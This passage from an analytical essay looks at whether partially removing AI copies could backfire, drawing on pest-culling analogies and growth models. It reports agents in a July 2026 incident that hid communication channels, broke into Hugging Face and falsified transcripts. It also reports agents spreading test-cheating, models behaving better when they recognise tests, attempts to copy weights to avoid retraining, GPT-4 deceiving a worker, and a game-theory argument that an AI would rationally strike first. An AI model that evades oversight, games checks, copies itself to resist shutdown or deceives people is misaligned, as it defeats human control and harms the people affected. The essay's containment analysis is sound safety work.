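Of the four routes to backfire, refilling is the most likely to carry over to AI, because people can download an open-weight model again after every removal. Wariness could matter too, particularly when copies share what they learn. Movement and breeding back depend on territories and competition for food, which have only weak counterparts among AI copies. No study has compared removing some copies of an AI system with removing none, so the verdicts below are judgements of how likely each response is.

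| Route | Agents that copy themselves | One company's copies | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and mixing | Only if a person or the AI plans it | Only if the company regroups the remaining copies | Possible, because users move to other sites |
| Breeding back | Probably makes up some of the loss | Only if software restarts copies automatically | Unlikely |
| Refilling from outside | Likely until someone closes the way in | Only if the company starts new copies | Very likely |
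| Wariness and resistance | Possible, but with little evidence so far | Already makes tests less reliable | Likely over time, because users can modify the model |

### How strong the response would have to be

A response causes backfire only if it outweighs the removal. A simple growth model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows what that takes. Suppose copies multiply at rate g, people remove them at rate h, and each removal prompts k new copies that would not otherwise have appeared. The net growth rate is:

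g − h + kh

Removal slows growth if k is below 1 and backfires if k is above 1, because each deleted copy then leads to more than one new copy. The table assumes that copies would double every ten days without removal and that people remove 5% of them a day.

| New copies per removal, k | Net growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 36 days |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 16 days |
| 1 | 6.9% | 10 days |
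| 1.5 | 9.4% | 7 days |

The population shrinks only if people remove more than 6.9% of the copies a day when k is 0, or more than 13.9% when k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, no removal rate shrinks it. In the disease model by Prentice and colleagues, by contrast, heavy enough culling always reduced infection.

The growth model gives more pessimistic results partly because it sets no limit on numbers. If every new copy instead needs a free machine, both ordinary growth and the response to removal slow down as the machines fill up. Copies would eventually occupy every machine without removal, but would level off at about 65% of the machines with removal at 5% a day, even if k is 1.5. If copies start on 1% of the machines, there would be more of them with removal than without it for about the first 73 days, and fewer after that. Where machines are scarce, even a strong response to removal causes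 only a temporary backfire, though a lot of harm could happen in those 73 days.

Nobody has measured k for an AI system. The closest figures come from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. About half of those seized in December 2022 came back, as did all of those seized the following May. Counting only these returns, k was about 0.5 for the December seizures and 1 for the May seizures. A returning site replaces only itself, so k could have exceeded 1 only if the seizures also encouraged new competitors to open.

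### Movement and mixing

Territorial neighbours keep a badger in place, but an AI copy has none. A copy spreads if it can find another machine, get in and run there, and deleting a different copy doesn't make any of these steps easier. If copies spread more after a removal, that would therefore have to be a deliberate response, either chosen by the AI or programmed by whoever released it. Such a response is possible, since models have tried to copy themselves under pressure in tests, but researchers set up those tests to provoke this behaviour.

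Mixing, the other half of the badger explanation, has a closer counterpart in AI systems. Agents that work together read one another's output, and bad behaviour can spread between them like an infection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid linked 256 agents in a network, made one of them cheat in every round, and let each agent see the latest work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

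Vaid also varied how the agents were linked. In some networks an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of one another, somewhat like a badger group, while in others the links were random. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. The badger explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiment had little power to detect one of this size, so the result may be due to chance.

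If the difference is real, a company that shut down some of its agents and regrouped the rest could spread the behaviour it was trying to stop. It could easily avoid this by restarting the remaining agents from scratch. A self-copying population has no manager to regroup it, so mixing would increase only if the copies looked for new contacts themselves.

With open-weight models, the users move. After Civitai's ban they took the banned models to other sites, much as bats scatter to other roosts.

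### Breeding back

Breeding back depends on competition for something scarce. For AI copies, that would be computing power, stolen access to machines or, for copies that pay rent, customers. Agents do sometimes obstruct one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one group of agents complained that another was blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. Removing the second group would have let the first work faster.

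But these agents also pooled their computing power, which animals can't do with the grass they compete for. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started their message board ran short of its computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more. The successor became the main coordinator, so scarcity led to an orderly replacement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the successor sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Removing it might have had little lasting effect, since another agent could have picked up its notes and the other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere.

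Self-copying agents would probably make up some of their losses if they had already taken over most of the vulnerable servers. How much they make up depends on how people remove them. If owners only delete the copy, the server is still vulnerable and another copy can take it over, just as killing a rat leaves grain for other rats. If owners wipe the server and repair the flaw, other copies can't use it either.

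Removal could increase the total only if crowding harmed the copies badly, as it does with tadpoles that share too little food. Crowding could harm copies by making them easier to detect. In early July, OpenAI's agents were so active that they crashed a shared server, and the crash brought in the security team. A smaller group might have stayed hidden for longer, so removing some copies could, in principle, protect the rest from discovery. There is no evidence that this has happened, and a smaller group would also do less damage while it was hidden.

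Competition matters less for the other two kinds of system. A company decides how many copies it runs. Many online services automatically restart a program that stops, which would replace each deleted copy with exactly one new copy, but the company can turn this off. Open-weight models on private computers hardly compete, because one person's copy doesn't use up anything that another person's copy needs.

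### Refilling from outside

Animals can reinvade a cleared area only if some live nearby and have a way in. For an open-weight model, the equivalent conditions hold almost everywhere. Deleting a copy from a computer leaves the same file on download sites and other people's disks, and the owner can get it again within hours. Any attempt to eradicate such a model would therefore face a permanent risk of reinvasion.

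Refilling usually restores a population without increasing it, though. In the growth model, a user who downloads a deleted AI model again brings k to 1 at most. k would exceed 1 only if the ban also led other people to download the AI model, out of curiosity or fear of losing access. This is plausible because bans attract attention, but download counts wouldn't be enough to confirm it, since many people who save a file before it disappears never run it.

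Infected machines that a clean-up misses are like the land around a culled area. Self-copying agents can spread from them back to a cleaned server until someone repairs the flaw the agents used.

The number of running copies of a company's own system can recover only if the company starts more, which can happen by mistake. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but from May some had used a shared software store to leave messages for one another. On 5 July, after the crash, the security team blocked one route the agents had used and removed exposed passwords. It later rebuilt the store, which also wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages in the store. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board by 13 July, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

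This is the clearest real case of partial suppression of AI agents. The serious damage came after the first board was wiped, which resembles backfire, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of new agents on 8 July, and there is no sign that they were reacting to the loss of that board. The tendency to look for such channels came from the model's training, and wiping the board did not change it. OpenAI later found that the tendency had been growing during training. Leaving the old board in place would probably have been worse, since the new agents would have found everything already on it.

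### Wariness and resistance

A population can become wary only if its animals differ from one another or can learn. Exact copies of a model start out the same, so a detector that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose a trap has an independent 90% chance of catching each of 1,000 rats. It will miss about 100 and has almost no chance of catching them all. If a new detector has a 90% chance of working on a particular model, it has a 90% chance of finding all 1,000 identical copies and a 10% chance of finding none. The expected number of survivors is 100 in both cases, but eradication is realistic only with the identical copies.

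Real copies of a model are less uniform than this, because their behaviour depends on their instructions and on what they have read. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Some agents that came across the message board refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. A detector for bad behaviour could therefore catch some copies and miss others.

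Copies can also learn from one another, as the sperm whales seem to have done. Only 7% of Vaid's agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it visible, 34% of agents (59 of 172) still cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. A team that catches bad behaviour should therefore remove the example as well as mark it wrong.

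The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid's agents learned to cheat on a task rather than to avoid removal, so the experiments show that a habit can spread between agents, but not that wariness would.

Sorting may also explain what looks like learning in a real incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have gathered agents that would have misbehaved anyway, just as hunting may leave behind elk that were always cautious.

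Learned habits may also be easier to erase in AI than in animals. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Handing over to a fresh agent with only the first agent's written notes removed most of this difference, bringing the rate down to 39%. An operator can restart its own agents this way, but not copies outside its control.

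Selection between copies of a model needs inherited differences, which exact copying doesn't produce. Open-weight models are the most likely to acquire such differences, because users can retrain a model, share the result and keep whichever version gets past a filter. These users would be selecting versions as breeders select animals, and they might favour versions that avoid detection even if the model itself has no such aim.

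Within companies, the clearest counterpart to trap-shyness is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it didn't necessarily act on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audit, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The audit didn't establish whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

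*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at an artificial task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only this task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a developer who withdraws the models that fail its tests could keep some that behave well mainly when they recognise a test. Training against detected misbehaviour can likewise leave undetected misbehaviour in place.

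Monitoring models in use is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. METR found that agents in the July incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not to avoid a shutdown, but investigators rely on the same transcripts to work out what happened.

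### Acting before the removal starts

An AI system might read about a planned shutdown and act first, whereas a rat can't know that a helicopter will drop poison next week. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's would have good reason to act first. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack can be anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown. The numbers in the model represent how well each side does.

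| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, if humans are going to attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If they aren't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by waiting. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack even though both would do better at peace. Salib and Goldstein add that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

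An AI could also prepare for a shutdown without attacking anyone, by spreading copies of itself across the internet. Partial suppression is most vulnerable to this response. The AI would make the extra copies before anyone removed the first one, so a comparison that started on the day of the shutdown would miss them.

The argument depends heavily on the chosen numbers, which reflect an assumption that attacking is usually worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other possible games, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. The argument also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose success is worth 5,000 to the AI, and a failed attack or a shutdown leaves it with nothing. An AI that is sure of being left alone should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it thinks there is a 90% chance of a shutdown, that threshold falls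 to 6%.

This calculation matters for two proposed responses to the problem. Gruetzemacher argues that stronger infrastructure and credible containment plans would deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less certain. That should work well on an AI with something to lose, but poorly on one that already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs something to lose by letting them own property, make contracts and sue. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that discusses their idea, acknowledges that giving rights to AIs that show signs of misalignment appears risky. One obvious risk is that an AI with money could rent more computers and run more copies of itself.

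Salib and Goldstein apply their argument to AI of roughly human ability, and consider existing systems weak enough for people to control. They also treat all copies of an AI as one player, reasoning that copies with the same goals could coordinate. OpenAI's agents coordinated only partly, since some blocked others' work and some refused to take part. Still, language models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere in tests where they learned of unwelcome retraining. This already gives some support to the weaker claim that expecting interference can prompt copying.

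People anticipate removal too. At least one seller of denial-of-service attacks registered a spare domain months before the FBI seized the original. Users of open-weight models could save copies as soon as a government proposed a ban.

### Speed and human helpers

Rats take weeks to produce a litter, which gives an eradication team time to finish between generations. AI systems can be copied too quickly to allow such a gap. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI can "instantly clone itself", which is nearly true of starting another copy on a machine that already holds the weights. Copying the weights to a new machine takes longer. At one gigabit per second, the 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiments would take about 16 minutes to transfer, and a 5,000-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours.

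Habits can spread between AI systems even faster than weights. The technology site tbreak describes a group of AI agents that had legitimately solved 37 mathematical problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group used it to get the remaining 34 problems past the checker in 27 minutes, so a weekly review of the agents' work would have come far too late.

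AI systems also have more human helpers than most pests. People took goats back to cleared islands in the Galápagos, but few people want rats. Millions of people want AI models, and anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can restore it elsewhere. Others help without knowing it, like the owner of an infected TV box. AI systems can recruit people too. Salib and Goldstein describe an early safety test in which GPT-4 had to hire someone online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

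### What favours the people removing copies

AI copies depend on hardware they can't make themselves. A handful of companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, while no one controls the supply of grass that grazing animals eat. Restricting the supply of new chips works slowly, because it doesn't affect the ones already in use, but over several years it would limit how far a population of large models could grow.

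Large models are also much easier to find than small ones. If a 119-gigabyte model needs two high-end GPUs, a 5,000-gigabyte model would need about 80 by simple proportion. Someone has to own, power and cool those GPUs, and would probably notice if they were busy with work nobody had ordered. Removal may therefore work best against the most capable systems and leave less capable ones behind. It could look like a failure if judged by the number of copies left, even if it prevented most of the harm.

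A captured copy of an AI system is far more useful than a captured rat, because investigators can run it thousands of times and test detectors on it without warning the copies still at large. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate the July incident. Once a detector works, people can install it on every machine they control within a day, but this also spreads its flaws. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and fixes can be copied as easily as detectors.

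Some copies may help with the removal. In tbreak's account, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking for fakes, warning others and filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they didn't. The goat hunters on Isabela had to trick their Judas goats into helping, but AI agents might help willingly if developers gave them someone to report to.

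### The order and timing of a shutdown

The first removal can warn the remaining copies and the people who run them, so a team should find out as much as it can beforehand about how the copies spread, how they communicate and where new ones come from. It should then close as many of these routes as possible at the same time. If it deletes copies one provider at a time, the rest can move to providers it has not yet reached.

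The population grows while a team prepares, so waiting makes sense only if growth is slow. Suppose there are 20 copies and an immediate sweep has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance of getting them all is 12%. Suppose also that ten days of preparation would cut the miss rate to 2%. If the copies double every ten days, there would be 40 by then, and the team would have a 45% chance of getting them all. If they double every three days, there would be about 200, and the chance would be under 2%. These figures assume that the sweep misses each copy independently, so a team facing identical copies could do much better or much worse.

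If eradication is no longer possible, a sweep can still delay the population's growth. Removing 90% of a population that doubles every ten days sets it back by 33 days, provided the removal prompts no extra copying. If the population doubles every three days, the delay is only ten days. The benefit will disappear unless the team uses that time to repair flaws or block downloads.

OpenAI's response in July failed mainly because the company acted before anyone had put the evidence together. An internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the people leading the response on 5 July didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, repaired the server and restarted the tests within days. Pausing the tests until they understood the cause of the crash would probably have helped more than cleaning up the server more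 thoroughly. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, a week after the agents had gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems.

The right order of steps also depends on whether any system is adapting to the response. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, which stop once people break the links between systems, from hostile AI that works against the response. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. A partial shutdown carries little risk of backfire in an accident, so speed matters more than completeness. Against a hostile AI, a hasty and incomplete removal could warn it, so containment should come first. In the first hours, people may not know which they are facing. Isolating the affected machines without deleting anything is a sensible first step in both cases, because it stops the spread and keeps copies for investigators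 to study.

### Fear of backfire as a reason to do nothing

Anyone who wants an AI system left running could use the badger trial as an excuse. They could argue that removing only some copies might make matters worse, so it is safer to leave them all alone until someone can guarantee complete removal. That guarantee may never come, and there could be many more copies in the meantime.

Backfire is unusual even among animals, although the argument treats it as the normal result of partial removal. The most common result of the online takedowns was a temporary fall. In the growth model, removal is worth doing whenever k is below 1, even if it doesn't stop the growth. At k = 0.5, half of the effort is wasted, but starting from 100 copies and removing 5% a day would still leave about 380 after a month, compared with 800 without removal.

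Waiting is sometimes right. A team may have a detection method that will work only once, or a light removal tomorrow may spoil a thorough one planned for next week. These are reasons to change the plan or delay it by a stated time, but not to leave the copies alone indefinitely.

People who fear that k is above 1 can also try to measure it. A response team that knows of several hundred infected networks could clean a randomly chosen half first, then compare how many new infections appear around each group over the next few days. This would be like the badger trial on a much shorter timescale, and would delay help for the other half by only a few days. If the population is growing fast, even that delay may be too long, and the team would have to act on its best guess. For agents that copy themselves, the best guess is that k is below 1 as long as the team repairs each machine it cleans.
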